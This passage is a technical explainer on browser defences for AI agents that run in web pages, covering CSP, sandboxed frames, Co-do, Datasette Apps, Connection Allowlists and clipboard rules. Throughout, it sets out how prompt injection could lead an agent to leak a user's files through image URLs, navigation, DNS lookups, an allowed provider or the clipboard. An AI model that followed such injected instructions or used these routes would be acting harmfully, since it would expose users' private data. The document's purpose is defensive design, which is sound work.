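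```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; connect-src 'self' https://api.model.example
```

The `connect-src` directive covers connections that scripts open, including `fetch()` calls and WebSockets. Images have their own directive, `img-src`. This policy doesn't include it, so the browser falls back on `default-src` and loads images only from agent.example.

Image addresses can carry data. An attacker might inject an instruction for the model to end its answer with an image from attacker.example whose address contains a line from the user's document. If the page displays answers as formatted text, the browser requests the image and sends the line to the attacker without any tool call. The policy above prevents this, but its `connect-src` part alone would not.

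CSP limits where a page can submit forms only if the developer writes out the `form-action` directive, which has no fallback. CSP has no directive for navigation by scripts, although its designers once proposed one called `navigate-to`. A script can therefore send the tab to attacker.example with stolen text in the address. The user may notice that the page has disappeared, but only after the attacker has received the text.

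The other common tool is the sandboxed iframe. An iframe displays one page inside another. If the developer adds the `sandbox` attribute, the browser removes most of the inner page's powers and gives it an opaque origin, so the same-origin policy separates it from the outer page even if the outer page supplied its content. The developer can restore individual powers with keywords such as `allow-scripts`. If the content comes from the outer page's own origin, restoring both `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin` lets a script in the frame reach the outer page and remove the sandbox.

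Sandboxing a frame does not by itself stop its scripts from using `fetch()` to send data to any server. A developer running untrusted code therefore needs both a sandbox, to keep the code away from the page's secrets, and a CSP, to stop it from sending out the data the page gives it.

### Co-do, a file agent in a browser tab

Paul Kinlan, who promotes web technology to developers for Google and writes the blog AI Focus, built Co-do in January 2026 to find out whether a browser could do the work of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for handling files on the user's computer. Cowork confines its agent in a local container that takes up several gigabytes. Kinlan argued that browsers already contain a sandbox that their makers have spent 30 years adapting to handle hostile code.

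In Co-do, the user selects a folder, chooses a model provider and enters an API key. Co-do offers a chat window and gives the model tools for working with the files. In *the browser is the sandbox*, Willison describes giving Co-do a folder of blog drafts and asking for the three most recently edited. The agent read the files' dates and replied with a table of names and dates.

Co-do reaches the folder through the File System Access API, which lets a page read and change files in a folder the user has picked. The page cannot access anything outside that folder. Willison believed that only Chrome supported this API. He also found an older alternative, a file-selection field with the `webkitdirectory` attribute, which works in Firefox, Safari and Chrome. It gives a page read-only access to a whole directory, which would suit an agent that only answers questions about files.

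Co-do uses CSP to limit network access. Its `connect-src` list allows connections to three model providers, so a script in the page cannot use `fetch()` to send a file to attacker.example, whatever the model has read. The list can be short because Co-do's tools work on local files and don't need to browse the web, unlike those of Mozilla.ai's Wasm agents.

The tools run as WebAssembly in web workers, which are background threads that can't access the page's DOM. A faulty tool therefore can't rewrite the chat window or read a key from a form field. Workers can still call `fetch()`, so they need network rules as much as the page does. A worker script loaded from a server takes its CSP from that server's response rather than from the page, which a developer who sets a strict policy only on the page can easily overlook.

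Co-do displays the model's output in a sandboxed frame. An answer may include HTML that the model copied from a hostile file, and the sandbox keeps this HTML away from the page that holds the API key and has access to the folder. Applying network rules to such a frame is awkward, so Kinlan puts one frame inside another to make the rules reach the inner frame, which contains the untrusted content. Willison calls the technique complex and complains that sandboxed frames have very little documentation, especially on how browsers differ.

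Other weaknesses don't involve the network. The agent can damage or overwrite files in the chosen folder if it has write permission, although Co-do has approval settings for such operations. It could also write a harmful file, such as a document with a malicious macro, and the browser's rules would no longer apply once the user opened that file in another program. Separately, Co-do displays a warning that file contents go to the selected AI provider.

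### How data can leave through an allowed provider

Anyone who uses a remote model has to trust its provider with their data. A CSP that permits the provider's address may also let other people receive that data, because the browser checks where a request goes but not whose account it uses.

All customers of a model provider normally use the same address, and an attacker can be a customer too. If a malicious script runs in the agent's page and the provider lets customers upload files, the script can upload the user's documents with the attacker's API key. The attacker can then download them from their own account. The `connect-src` list allows the upload because it includes the provider's address, and CORS allows it because the provider accepts requests from web pages.

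An injected instruction alone probably could not do this in Co-do, because the model can only call tools and the page's code supplies the key. The danger is greater for an agent that runs JavaScript written by the model or has a tool that sends requests with any headers the model chooses.

Data can also leave through tools that run on the provider's servers. If the page has enabled a web-fetch tool, an injected instruction may cause the model to put private text in a URL at attacker.example and fetch it. The provider's server makes that request, so the page's CSP has no effect on it. Only the provider's limits remain, such as Anthropic's rule that the URL must already have appeared in the conversation.

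A developer can add a path to the provider's address in `connect-src` so that the page can reach the provider's chat interface but not its file uploads. The chat interface would still accept anyone's API key. A stricter option is to let the page contact only its own server, which adds the API key and forwards only the expected type of request. This requires the developer to run a server, which a page like Co-do otherwise avoids. If the model runs inside the browser, the page doesn't need the provider on its list of allowed addresses once it has downloaded the model's files.

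### Running model-written code beside a private database

Datasette is Willison's open-source software for exploring and publishing databases. *Datasette Apps* (Willison, 2026) describes a plugin he released in June 2026 that hosts small HTML and JavaScript applications alongside the data. People can write these apps by hand, but he expects language models to write many of them. The form for creating an app includes a prompt that the user can paste into a chatbot, and the prompt contains the structure of the chosen databases. Datasette Agent, his AI assistant for Datasette, can write and edit apps directly.

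The apps therefore run code that perhaps nobody has read, on a site where the user is logged in and may have access to private tables. Datasette puts each app in a frame with these settings:

| Setting | Effect on the app |
|---|---|
| `sandbox="allow-scripts allow-forms"` | It can run scripts and use forms, but cannot read the surrounding page, its cookies or its `localStorage` |
| `default-src 'none'` | It cannot load or connect to anything unless another directive permits it |
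| `script-src 'unsafe-inline'` | Scripts in its own HTML can run, but it cannot load script files from a server |
| `style-src 'unsafe-inline'` | The same applies to styles |
| `img-src data: blob:` | It can show images that it contains or generates, but none from a server |

Allowing `'unsafe-inline'` adds little risk here because Datasette already treats all of the app's code as untrusted. In most policies it is a weakness, because it lets an attacker's injected scripts run.

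Browsers usually receive a CSP in the headers of a response. Datasette supplies the app's HTML through the frame's `srcdoc` attribute, so the app has no separate response with headers. Willison instead puts the policy in a `<meta>` tag at the top of the HTML. He worried that a script in the app could delete or change that tag.

He had this tested in Chromium and Firefox in April 2026, with results in Willison (2026), *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe?* Scripts in a sandboxed frame tried removing the tag, modifying it, replacing the entire document, and navigating the frame to a `data:` address, which contains a page's content in the address itself. The policy survived every attempt. The browser adopts the policy when it parses the tag, and later changes to the tag have no effect. The tag therefore has to come before any scripts, because a script above it would run before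 the policy existed. The tests did not include Safari.

These results show that a script can't remove the policy, but the policy restricts only what its directives cover. The directives in the table do not include `form-action`, and no CSP directive stops a script from navigating its own frame. An app could try to put database query results into an address at attacker.example and load that address in its frame. The surrounding page can prevent this by using `frame-src` in its own policy to limit which addresses its frames may load. Datasette may well have such a rule, but a developer who copies only the published combination would need to add one.

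### The channel for approved queries

With these settings, an app can do almost nothing useful, so Willison had to let it reach the data in a controlled way. A query now works as follows:

1. The app sends a message to the surrounding page with the SQL query it wants to run. SQL is the standard language for database queries.
2. The page checks that the query is for a database on the app's approved list.
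3. Datasette runs the query with read-only access, and the page passes the rows back to the app.

The first version used `postMessage()`, the browser's general function for sending messages between frames. Willison learned from a language model, which he thinks was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that if the frame somehow loaded code from an untrusted site, that code could send the same messages. He doubted this could happen in Datasette Apps, but he switched to `MessageChannel`, which creates a private connection between the page and the app. That connection closes when the frame moves to a different page, so a hostile page that replaced the app could not use it to run queries.

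Apps can't use their own SQL to write to the database. Someone must first save a specific query in Datasette, such as one that adds an item to a to-do list, and approve it for the app. The app can then supply the title and due date but can't change the query into one that deletes the list. The Chromium Projects similarly advises extensions to accept only narrow inputs from pages.

Datasette also displays a log of the queries an app has run and the connections its CSP blocked. In Willison's timeline demo, a search for "usercontent" finds entries with images hosted by GitHub, and the log shows that the browser refused to load them. A page-hosted agent usually receives only a vague network error when a connection is blocked, so the log could help both the developer and the model that wrote the app. Willison has also built an experiment that lets users click to allow a blocked site.

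### The leak that Claude Fable 5 found

Some apps need to load content from other sites, so Willison let users add addresses to their own apps' CSP. He then had Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 evaluate the plugin's security, and it found an attack that used this feature:

1. A user who may create apps but can't see the private tables writes an app that reads every table it can find and sends the contents to an outside server.
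2. The user adds that server to the app's list of permitted addresses.
3. The user persuades an administrator to open the app.
4. The app's queries now run with the administrator's access, and the browser lets the app send the private tables to the attacker's server.

The sandbox kept the app out of the surrounding page, and the browser enforced the CSP as written. The mistake was to let the author of untrusted code choose where the code could send data, while other people's permissions determined which data it could read. This is a confused deputy problem, like the one WHATWG describes for careless CORS headers, with the administrator's session as the deputy.

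In the corrected version, only users with the new `apps-set-csp` permission, which Willison intends for trusted staff, can add any address. Administrators can also use the `allowed_csp_origins` setting to approve a list of addresses from which ordinary users may choose. His example is cdnjs.cloudflare.com, a public host for JavaScript libraries. An app could still put private text in a request to that host, but an attacker would need access to the host's traffic to read it.

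The same reasoning applies to saved write queries. If an administrator opens an app that is allowed to read private tables and write to a table the app's author can see, the app could copy private data into that table. No CSP would prevent this, because the data would never leave Datasette. Whoever approves a write query for an app therefore needs to consider who can read the table it changes.

### The Connection-Allowlist header

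Chrome 152, released on 25 August 2026, introduced Connection Allowlists, according to its release notes (2026). The page's server sends a list of permitted destinations in a header, and the browser checks each destination against the list before opening a connection. Chrome's *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026), which announced the public test, lists sites that run generated or untrusted code as the first use case.

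For the agent at agent.example, the header could look like this:

```
Connection-Allowlist: (response-origin "https://api.model.example/v1/*"); report-to=leaks
```

The word `response-origin` stands for the origin that served the page. The quoted entry permits any address under `/v1/` at the model provider. The final part sets where the browser sends reports of blocked connections. A second header, `Connection-Allowlist-Report-Only`, produces the reports without blocking anything, so developers can see what a page connects to before they enforce a list.

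The draft specification, edited by Google's Mike West, defines how browsers handle mistakes in the header (West, *Connection Allowlists*). If one entry is invalid, the browser skips it, and connections to that destination fail. If the developer forgets the parentheses, the browser ignores the whole list and the page has no protection. An empty pair of parentheses blocks every connection. Chrome's developer tools show parsing errors, which are worth checking because a page with an ignored header appears to work normally.

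West gives three reasons for not simply extending CSP. CSP makes developers set rules for each type of content, although a leak through a font request is as serious as one through a script. Its syntax produces long headers. And it doesn't cover every interface through which a page can connect.

The new header's main advantage over CSP is the kinds of connection it covers. Report URI's *Connection Allowlist*, a setup guide from a company that collects violation reports, instead describes control over paths as the main practical advantage, using the example of a list that permits `/v1/*` on a server but not `/collect`. CSP addresses can include paths too, although the new header's patterns are more flexible.

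### Connections that CSP misses

Connection Allowlists also restrict navigation. Chromium's developers wrote shared browser tests for the feature, which appear in Mozilla's *Sync PR 59539*. The tests require the browser to block ordinary links, links that open a new tab and calls to `window.open()` if the destination is not on the list. A script would therefore fail if it tried to send a document to an unlisted site by putting the text in the address of a new page.

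A page can also send data out less visibly through DNS prefetching, which has the browser look up a domain name in advance so that a later connection starts faster. If a script requests a lookup of `salary-48000.attacker.example`, the query normally ends up at the attacker's name server, where the attacker can read the salary from the name even if the browser never connects to a website. Under a Connection Allowlist, the browser refuses the lookup unless an entry on the list matches the name. It ignores the entry's path and port because a lookup has neither.

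WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in browsers, connects the user's computer directly to others, whose addresses a developer can't list in advance. A Connection Allowlist header therefore blocks all WebRTC connections unless the developer adds `webrtc=allow`, which permits all of them. Chromium prevents the page's code from creating the connection object. A separate part of the browser also withholds the network access that WebRTC needs, in case an attacker has taken over the process that runs the page.

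A Connection Allowlist also has a single setting for redirects, which blocks or allows all of them and can't limit them to listed addresses. A server can answer a request by sending the browser to a different address, so an allowed server may pass data on to one that isn't allowed. Many legitimate sites have a link such as `/go?to=...` that forwards visitors to whatever address follows, and an attacker can use it as a relay. By default, a page with a Connection Allowlist can't follow any redirect, even one back to its own origin. Setting `redirects=allow` permits redirects to any destination, according to the Chromium developers' notes in Mozilla's *Sync PR 58627*.

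That choice causes problems for ordinary websites, which use redirects for logins and moved pages. A developer who needs redirects can keep a CSP as well. CSP checks every step of a redirect, as West's draft acknowledges, although Report URI's announcement of its support for the header implies that `connect-src` lets an allowed server redirect a request anywhere. If an allowed server redirects a request to attacker.example, the request fails under CSP unless attacker.example is also on the policy's list. However, CSP ignores paths after a redirect, and it does not help with redirects when a script navigates the tab.

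The header also covers WebSockets, WebTransport and some connections that developers may forget their pages make. Chrome's *FedCM* (2026) warns that sign-in through an outside identity provider may stop working unless the site adds the provider to its list. In July 2026, Chromium's developers were still extending the header to requests from the browser's payment interface (Mozilla has their notes on the tests).

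### What a Connection Allowlist leaves open

Under the Connection Allowlists specification, the header applies to one page or worker, not to the whole origin. This is narrower than Helme's summary, written during the feature's trial, that "Any outbound connection from the page is in scope. Period." A script in a restricted page might open another page from the same site that has no list, and send the data from there. An agent like Alibaba's Page Agent, which runs inside a site's own pages, is exposed to this if the site protects only some of them. A sandboxed frame avoids the problem because no other page shares its opaque origin.

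Service workers are a related exception because they follow their own list. These background scripts can answer a page's requests or make new ones for it, so a strict header on the page gives limited protection if its service worker will fetch any address the page names. The rule also doesn't cover messages between frames, so a restricted frame can send data to a less restricted one with `postMessage()`.

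The explainer that accompanies the draft, WICG's *Connection Allowlists*, deliberately leaves out side channels, which carry information through effects not designed for communication. For example, one page could keep the processor busy in a pattern while another page on the same computer times how quickly its own code runs. Browsers also limit how many connections can be open at once, so one page can use them all up and another can detect this. These methods need a cooperating page on the same machine. They are also much slower than a normal request, so they matter more for a short secret such as an API key than for a folder of documents.

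Like a path in CSP, a pattern in the header can restrict the agent to one part of an allowed provider's service, but the browser still doesn't check whose account receives the data.

### Setting a stricter list for a frame

Developers who run model-written code often want one allowlist for the page and a stricter one for the frame that contains the code. The page has to contact a model provider, but the frame shouldn't connect to any server. A frame that gets its content from `srcdoc` has no response headers, so it can't set its own stricter allowlist.

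Brandon Maslen of Microsoft proposed a solution in a June 2026 *Intent to Prototype*. Under the proposal, the developer adds a `connectionAllowlist` attribute to the iframe, and the browser loads the content only if the content accepts the restriction. Content from another server can accept by sending a list that is at least as strict, or by sending a header that names the surrounding page's origin. A `srcdoc` or `data:` frame accepts automatically. The restriction then applies to any frames and workers created inside that frame, which can tighten it but not loosen it.

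The consent requirement prevents a hostile page from embedding another site and blocking some of its connections to make it misbehave. The proposal copies this requirement from an existing CSP feature, the `csp` attribute on frames, which works in much the same way and is described in W3C's *Content Security Policy: Embedded Enforcement*.

For a database plugin like Datasette Apps, the new attribute could block an app's navigation, forms and DNS lookups with one rule. West reported in June that developers in Chrome's trial had asked for this kind of control. Maslen's proposal set no release date, but Chromium's source code already contains parts of the feature. That code compares two lists by checking whether their entries are identical text. A frame that permits only `https://api.model.example/v1/*` would therefore fail a requirement of `https://api.model.example/*`, even though its own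 list is narrower. This errs on the side of safety but will probably confuse developers.

### The W3C reviewers and the other browsers

In November 2025, Google asked the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews the design of new web features, to examine the proposal. Its reviewer, Toreini (2026), called the goal good and the proposal generally sensible, but raised several concerns. No other browser maker had taken a position. The group wanted West to address some of the more important side channels, and it asked for evidence that average developers, not only sophisticated ones, wanted the feature.

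Toreini's most specific concern was the reporting system. When the browser blocks a connection, its report includes the address of the blocked request. A script could deliberately request a blocked address with private data in it, and the report would send that data to whoever runs the reporting service.

West (2026) replied that the page's server chooses the reporting service in its own headers, so an attacker would need control of those headers. This is a reasonable answer for theft by an outsider, but an honest site's reporting company could still receive fragments of a user's private documents when an agent tries to send them elsewhere. Developers who handle sensitive data may prefer to collect the reports themselves.

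West said that a list of addresses is a poor tool for controlling side channels such as processor use, and that a narrow, explicit goal makes the feature easier to judge. He said that most people who now ask him for the feature want to sandbox untrusted content generated by agents. He cited Kinlan's post on Co-do and OpenAI's kit for building apps inside ChatGPT, and said that Microsoft and Google were both interested in this use. This is good evidence of demand among companies that build AI products, but it doesn't quite answer the question about average developers.

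In June 2026, Toreini asked whether differences between CSP reports and allowlist reports could reveal anything when a site uses both. West answered that the browser checks CSP first and stops at the first policy that blocks a request, so each blocked request produces only one of the two reports. He recalled that the allowlist report contains nothing that a CSP report lacks.

Mozilla and Apple have not said whether they will adopt the feature. Chromestatus's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) listed both as "No signal" in March, and CentralCSP's *Connection Allowlists* described their positions the same way in August. Firefox's test system runs the shared tests for the header, and Firefox fails most of them, but Mozilla imports such tests automatically, so their presence doesn't indicate its plans. Report URI predicts in its announcement that other browsers will support the header soon, but gives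 no reason. For now, Firefox and Safari ignore the header, so an agent's page in those browsers has only its CSP to limit where it can send data.

### CORS, CSP and Connection Allowlists compared

| | CORS | CSP | Connection Allowlists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule? | The server that receives the request | The developer of the page | The developer of the page |
| What does it block? | Reading responses from other origins, and sending requests that fail a preflight | Loading content from unlisted addresses and connecting to them from scripts; also forms, if the policy includes `form-action` | Connections to unlisted addresses, including navigation and DNS prefetching; by default, all redirects and WebRTC |
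| What does it miss? | Data sent in a simple request, or to any server that agrees to receive it | Navigation by scripts, WebRTC, DNS prefetching, and data sent to a listed address | Data sent to a listed address, messages between frames, less restricted pages of the same origin, and side channels |
| Can an extension strip it? | Yes, by adding headers to responses | Yes, if the policy is in a header; rewriting headers does not remove one in the page's HTML | Yes, by removing the header |
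| Where does it work? | All major browsers | All major browsers | Chrome 152 and later |

WICG's explainer treats attackers who can change response headers as out of scope for Connection Allowlists. These attackers include browser extensions with that power. Extensions that users installed to remove CSP may not remove the newer header yet, because an extension has to specify which headers it removes. But a relay extension such as FranzAI Bridge bypasses the allowlist without removing it, just as it bypasses a CSP.

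A developer who wants to protect users in every browser can send both a CSP and a Connection Allowlist. Chrome permits a connection only if it passes both, and other browsers apply the CSP. For untrusted code in a `srcdoc` frame, copying the CSP into a `<meta>` tag adds some protection against extensions, because the copy stays in force even if an extension strips every security header from the surrounding page.

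## What page code can read from and write to the clipboard

The clipboard lets a page-hosted agent exchange data with other sites and programs without making a network request, so CORS, CSP and Connection Allowlists don't apply to it. Browsers have separate clipboard rules, which restrict reading more than writing. An agent needs to write to the clipboard to copy its answer for the user, and to read from it to work on cells the user has copied from a spreadsheet.

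### Two ways to reach the clipboard

W3C's *Clipboard API and events* (2026) describes an older interface based on events and a newer one based on function calls.

With the older interface, the browser fires an event when the user copies, cuts or pastes, and page code that handles a paste event receives what the user is pasting. If the user presses Ctrl+V in the agent's chat box, the page gets the clipboard's contents without a permission prompt, because the key press shows what the user wanted. web.dev's *Unblocking clipboard access* includes examples in which those contents are files.

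The newer interface, the Async Clipboard API, also works outside these events. It has four functions:

- `readText()` returns the text on the clipboard.
- `read()` returns the clipboard's items and their formats, such as plain text, HTML or a PNG image, and the page then requests the format it wants.
- `writeText()` puts text on the clipboard.
- `write()` puts items on the clipboard in one or more formats.

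A developer can turn any of these into a tool for the model with one line of code, such as `navigator.clipboard.readText()`.

The Clipboard API works only in a secure context, such as an HTTPS page, and only while the page has focus. An agent left running in a background tab therefore can't use it. Web workers can't use it either, so the WebAssembly tools that the file agent Co-do runs in workers have no direct access to the clipboard.

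Page code can also create its own copy and paste events, but W3C requires browsers to stop these events from reading or changing the system clipboard, so an agent can't get a password from the clipboard by firing a fake paste event at its own page.

### How user activation works

Most clipboard calls depend on user activation, which only certain events can create. Nguyen (2023), in *[user-activation] Fix html/user-activation/activation-trigger-pointerevent.html WPT* quotes the HTML standard's main condition, that the event's `isTrusted` attribute must be true. The browser sets this attribute to true on events it generates and to false on events that page code generates, and page code can't change it.

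The event must also be of the right type. Pressing a mouse button or lifting a finger from a touchscreen counts, and so does pressing any key except Escape or a shortcut the browser reserves. Scrolling and moving the mouse do not count.

A qualifying event gives the page what the standard calls transient activation, which lasts until a timer runs out. Sticky activation, which records that the user has ever interacted with the page, doesn't expire. WebKit's *The User Activation API* explains that each browser maker chooses the length of the timer. Chrome's lasts five seconds, according to Eric (2020) in *browser basics user gestures*, who last verified the figure in June 2025. A Mozilla bug report describes Firefox blocking a clipboard read after the page had been idle for more than five seconds.

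Some functions, such as `window.open()`, use up the activation, according to MDN's *Transient activation*. W3C's clipboard checks only test whether the page has activation, so one click can cover several clipboard calls.

Safari is stricter. Rousso (2022) proposed matching other browsers in *increase transient activation duration to 5s*, and WebKit's developers then extended its general activation timer to five seconds, but Safari's clipboard functions used an older check. Hsieh (2022), a WebKit engineer, explained that this check normally covers only the code that handles the click. It can also cover code that runs after a timer or a network request, for up to one second.

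Two later sources suggest that the older check is still in use. Huang (2023), in *transient activation duration of Clipboard.readText is not 5 secs*, found that Safari on iOS refused a clipboard read if the user's finger stayed on the screen for more than about 750 milliseconds, even when the browser reported that the page had activation. Debian's copy of *UserGestureIndicator.h*, from version 2.50.5 of a WebKit package, still contains the one-second limit, with a separate limit for `fetch()`.

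### What each browser requires

The table shows the rules for a page that is in a secure context and has focus.

| | Chrome | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing plain text | Needs user activation or a granted permission | Needs user activation | Needs a call during the gesture or very soon after it |
| Writing without a gesture | Opens a permission prompt | Fails | Fails |
| Reading what the user copied from another site or program | Needs the `clipboard-read` permission, but no activation | Needs activation and a click on "Paste" | Needs a gesture and a click on "Paste" |
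| Reading what a page of the same origin wrote | Needs the same permission | Needs activation only | Needs a gesture only |
| Reading while the user is pasting | Needs no permission | Needs nothing more | Needs nothing more |
| How long the user's approval lasts | Across many reads and writes | For that read | For that read, or at most for that gesture |

The "Paste" confirmation is a small browser menu with "Paste" as its only option. The page can't draw this menu or click it from a script. In Safari, a click anywhere else cancels the read, according to WebKit's *Async Clipboard API*. The menu doesn't show what is on the clipboard, so a user who has forgotten copying a password an hour ago could still approve the read.

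Firefox 148 applied the same protection to `document.execCommand("paste")`, an older command that Firefox had previously blocked for web pages. Mozilla's developers wanted the command to work in Google Docs, which already used it in Safari. In *Expose execCommand("paste") with a pop-up menu to web content*, a bug thread that jrmuizel opened, the developer who made the change confirms that web pages cannot suppress the menu for content from another origin.

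Chrome asks the user once for the `clipboard-read` permission, as it does for local network access, and the answer can outlast the task. Stade (2022), a Chromium engineer, says a granted clipboard permission lasts across many reads and writes. Willee (2024), who was updating MDN's documentation, called the situation confusing and asked the specification's developers to confirm that they intended user activation, not this permission, to control reading. W3C's 2026 draft allows a read only after the user has used a "Paste" control from the browser or operating system. But it also lets browsers choose their own permission defaults and suggests that they could make a granted permission expire.

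A lasting permission has legitimate uses. A remote desktop page has to keep two computers' clipboards synchronized, and W3C notes that this requires access without a gesture. In a 2024 discussion of Firefox's plans, one participant also wanted a permission that companies could switch on or off for specific sites. Martin Thomson of Mozilla hoped Firefox would never have such a permission and wrote that "my own clipboard is routinely home to all sorts of secrets". The objection is stronger for an agent than for a remote desktop, because text the agent reads elsewhere can influence when it uses the permission.

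Chrome's exemption for real pastes dates from version 122. Stade (2024), in *Enable clipboard access via Async Clipboard API in event handlers*, announced it as a way to align Chrome with other browsers and added that Chrome already let a page write plain text after any user gesture. Three weeks later, Stade (2024) wrote that a general gesture would still not be enough to write anything beyond plain text.

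### Agents inside frames

If a site displays the agent in a frame from another origin, Chrome also requires the site to allow clipboard use in the frame's HTML:

```
<iframe src="https://agent.example"
        allow="clipboard-read; clipboard-write"></iframe>
```

This lets the frame use the API under the normal rules but doesn't grant the permission, so the user may still see a prompt. Cáceres (2020) reviewed a proposal to change W3C's specification so that browsers would refuse writes from frames without `clipboard-write`, but the 2026 draft's steps for reading and writing contain no such check.

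Willison's published frame settings for Datasette Apps don't include this attribute, so in Chrome an app written by a model shouldn't be able to use the Async Clipboard API. The app might still copy text with the older `document.execCommand("copy")` after the user clicks in it, since W3C notes that clipboard permissions currently apply only to the newer API.

### A ten-second task

Suppose the user of the agent at agent.example clicks "Run". The agent makes several model calls, which take ten seconds in total. It then calls `writeText()` to copy its answer and `readText()` to see what was on the clipboard. If the page has kept its focus and the user has not clicked again, the calls have these results:

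| Browser | Copying the answer | Reading the clipboard |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, permission not yet decided | Opens a prompt, and succeeds if the user allows it | Opens a prompt, and succeeds if the user allows it |
| Chrome, permission already granted | Succeeds without a prompt | Succeeds without a prompt |
| Firefox | Fails | Fails without showing the "Paste" menu |
| Safari | Fails | Fails without showing the "Paste" menu |

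The click on "Run" gave the page activation, but the activation expired before the agent had an answer. Chrome has had a permission prompt for clipboard writes since version 107. Vidas (2022) noticed the prompt on a website that wrote to the clipboard as the page loaded, and removed the code to avoid bothering visitors.

If the model had responded in three seconds, Chrome and Firefox would have allowed the copy, and Safari would probably have blocked it. A developer who tests a fast model in Chrome may therefore never see the fault. Both calls also fail in every browser if the user switches to another window during the wait, and ten seconds is long enough for many people to do that.

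The agent gets a more useful error from the clipboard API than from CORS. Debian's *Clipboard.cpp*, a copy of the clipboard code in Firefox 149, contains an error message that cites a lack of user activation. The page's code or the model can respond to that message by asking the user to click.

Most applications avoid the problem by displaying the answer with a "Copy" button:

```
copyButton.addEventListener("click", () => {
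  navigator.clipboard.writeText(answer);
});
```

The user's click on this button creates new activation, and the page writes immediately, so the call works in all three browsers. A "Paste" button works similarly for reading, except that Chrome may ask for permission, and Firefox and Safari usually show their own "Paste" menu. They skip the menu if the agent's page wrote the current clipboard contents.

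### Starting the write before the answer exists

A developer can also start the write during the click on "Run" and supply the text later. The page gives `write()` a promise, a JavaScript object that stands for a value that isn't ready yet:

```
runButton.addEventListener("click", () => {
  const answer = runAgent(task);
  navigator.clipboard.write([
    new ClipboardItem({ "text/plain": answer })
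  ]);
});
```

In the W3C's steps, the browser checks for activation or permission before it waits for the promise, so the model should be able to take ten seconds.

This technique began as a workaround for Safari. Ruiz (2021), in *Javascript Clipboard API write() does not work after await*, reported that copying a downloaded image worked in Chrome and Edge but failed in Safari. WebKit's developers advised starting the write in the click handler. Chrome didn't yet support promises here, so developers needed separate code for it. A comment from September 2025 confirms that the same code now works in all three browser engines. Brosset (2025), in *Constructing ClipboardItems from strings and Promises*, explains that Chrome and Edge 133 also accept ordinary strings, which developers previously had to wrap in a binary object.

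The technique is convenient but a poor choice for an agent. The user agrees to the write before there is any text to judge, and an injected instruction may change what the agent produces before the write happens. A "Copy" button at least lets the user read the answer first. The delayed write may also replace something the user has copied while waiting. When Hsieh considered relaxing Safari's rule, one of the conditions he suggested was that nothing else had tried to write to the clipboard since the gesture.

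### When an agent does the clicking

If Alibaba's Page Agent, which simulates clicks with page script, clicks a site's "Copy link" button, the button's code runs. But the simulated click doesn't count as user activation, so Firefox and Safari block the clipboard write and Chrome asks the user for permission.

However, Chrome and Firefox will let a simulated click copy text if the user really clicked somewhere in the page less than five seconds earlier. They check whether the page has user activation, not whether a real click started the running code. An employee who presses Enter to give Page Agent a task therefore briefly lets its simulated clicks copy text.

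Agents outside the page can produce input that the browser treats as real. Chrome's DevTools Protocol, a debugging interface, lets another program send mouse and keyboard input to a page, and the resulting events are trusted. Browser makers depend on automated input for their own tests; one test helper on Searchfox, a site for searching Firefox's source code, creates user activation by requesting an automated click on the page. An agent that moves the mouse through the operating system has the same effect, since the browser can't distinguish its clicks from a person's.

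In an agentic browser whose agent clicks in this way, a hostile page could use the agent to place text on the user's clipboard:

1. The user asks the agent to download an invoice.
2. The agent opens a hostile page and clicks a button labelled "Download".
3. The click creates user activation, and the button's code calls `writeText()` with a link or command that the attacker has chosen.
4. The browser allows the write without a prompt.
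5. The user later pastes, expecting something they copied earlier.

This works if the model clicks a button that looks relevant to its task, even if it doesn't follow an injected instruction. The model probably won't detect the change, because the new clipboard text doesn't appear in the page or in a screenshot of it.

A person who clicked the same button would also give the page clipboard access, but they would know they had clicked something on an unfamiliar site. The agent's user may have been looking at another window. Eric already called user activation a weak protection, partly because browsers sometimes grant privileges the user didn't intend, and an agent's clicks make this more likely.

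Browser makers could stop counting agents' clicks as user activation, but this would also break legitimate buttons that open windows or file pickers. More narrowly, they could keep counting these clicks but ask the user before the page changes the clipboard.

Reading the clipboard through an agent's click is harder than writing to it. Chrome still requires its clipboard permission, and Firefox and Safari still show the "Paste" menu for content copied from elsewhere. Yasskin (2025), writing for W3C's Technical Architecture Group, said browsers should at least require a user gesture before revealing the clipboard. Ideally, the browser would know that the user had seen a "paste" button or pressed the paste shortcut. The menu in Firefox and Safari comes close to this, but an agent that controls the whole computer's mouse could presumably click the menu too.

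### What a permitted read can reveal

A permitted read returns whatever the user or a program last copied, whether or not it relates to the task. If a user copies a password from a password manager and then asks an agent to "use the table I copied", the agent gets the password and normally passes it to the model provider. An injected instruction could also make the agent send the password elsewhere, unless the page restricts where it can connect.

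A lasting permission in Chrome exposes more of what the user copies, because an agent that has it can read the clipboard again whenever its page has focus, for example each time the user returns to the tab. It gets only the current contents, so it misses anything the user has since replaced by copying something else. W3C's draft also defines a `clipboardchange` event, which notifies a page that the clipboard has changed and lists the common formats available. If the change happens while the page lacks focus, the browser holds the event until focus returns. A page with the permission could use this event to read the new contents when the user comes back, without repeatedly checking for changes.

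Clipboard text can also bring a prompt injection into the agent. When a user copies from a website, that site's code can handle the copy event and substitute different text. W3C's specification includes sample code that does this, and says it doesn't try to prevent scripts from annoying or confusing users this way. A user could select a harmless paragraph on a hostile site and paste hidden instructions into the agent's chat box. Most people would notice if the pasted text was short, but they might not check three pages of it.

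Before a page reads the clipboard through the Async Clipboard API, Safari removes hidden content from HTML, and location data and other stored details from images. This helps against instructions hidden in a web page's formatting, but not against instructions in the plain text.

### Where written text can end up

After a permitted write, the text stays on the clipboard until something replaces it, and the user can paste it into any program. If the text is a shell command, pasting it into a terminal could delete files. If the text ends with a line break, some terminals run the command immediately.

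Browsers do check some formats. WebKit's developers were concerned that a page could copy HTML with a malicious script, which would run when the user pasted it into a carelessly written website. Safari therefore removes scripts and hidden elements from HTML before writing it to the clipboard, and it decodes and re-encodes images so that pages can't write corrupted ones. Firefox also cleans HTML and accepts only plain text, HTML and PNG images. W3C limits the formats because data in an unusual format might exploit a flaw in the program that receives it.

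Plain text goes through these checks essentially unchanged. A browser can't distinguish a harmful command from the answer to a programming question, so users have to read what an agent has copied before pasting it into a terminal.

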